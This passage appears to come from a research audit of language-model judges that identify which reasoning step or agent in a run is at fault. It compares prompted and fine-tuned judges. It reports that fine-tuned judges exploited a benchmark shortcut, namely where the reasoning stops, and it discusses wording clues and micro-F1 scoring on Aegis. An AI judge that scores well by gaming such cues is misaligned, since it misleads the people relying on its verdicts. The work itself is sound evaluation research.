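| Qwen2.5-1.5B, fine-tuned | 99.7 to 100 | 97.7 and 99.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned | 99.7 to 100 | 30.9 and 35.7 |
| Classifier that reads one step at a time | 100 | 9.0 |

The classifier can't detect where the reasoning stops, so its nine-point loss indicates how much the added text alone lowers scores. The prompted judges lost no more than that, while the fine-tuned ones lost far more. Qwen3-8B lost only 4.5 points before it was fine-tuned. So although every judge was tested on the same benchmark, whose labels could be predicted from where the reasoning ended, only the judges trained on it had come to depend on that cue.

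Xu and Gao also counted how often judges that had named the old stopping point changed their answer to the new one. None of the 361 correct answers by GPT-4.1 and Claude changed this way, and at most 8.4% of the fine-tuned judges' answers did. The fine-tuned judges would have passed on that count alone, but their wrong answers did move to later steps, mostly near the end of the run and seldom to the very last one.

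The clue in the faulty step's wording is harder to interpret. The step may contain traces of the added instruction, or it may state the mistake so plainly that a careful reader can spot it without reading anything else. Rewording the step barely changed the scores of GPT-4.1 and Claude, but the new wording made the same claims, so the judges could still have recognised the mistake from that step alone.

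The choice of score matters for judges too. On Aegis, another benchmark in the audit, the judge must name every agent at fault in a conversation. Micro-F1 differs from accuracy here because it gives credit for partly right answers. GPT-4.1 got a micro-F1 of 50.0%, and a rule that blames everyone got 49.2%. But GPT-4.1 named exactly the right set of agents in 20.7% of the conversations, compared with 1.5% for the rule.
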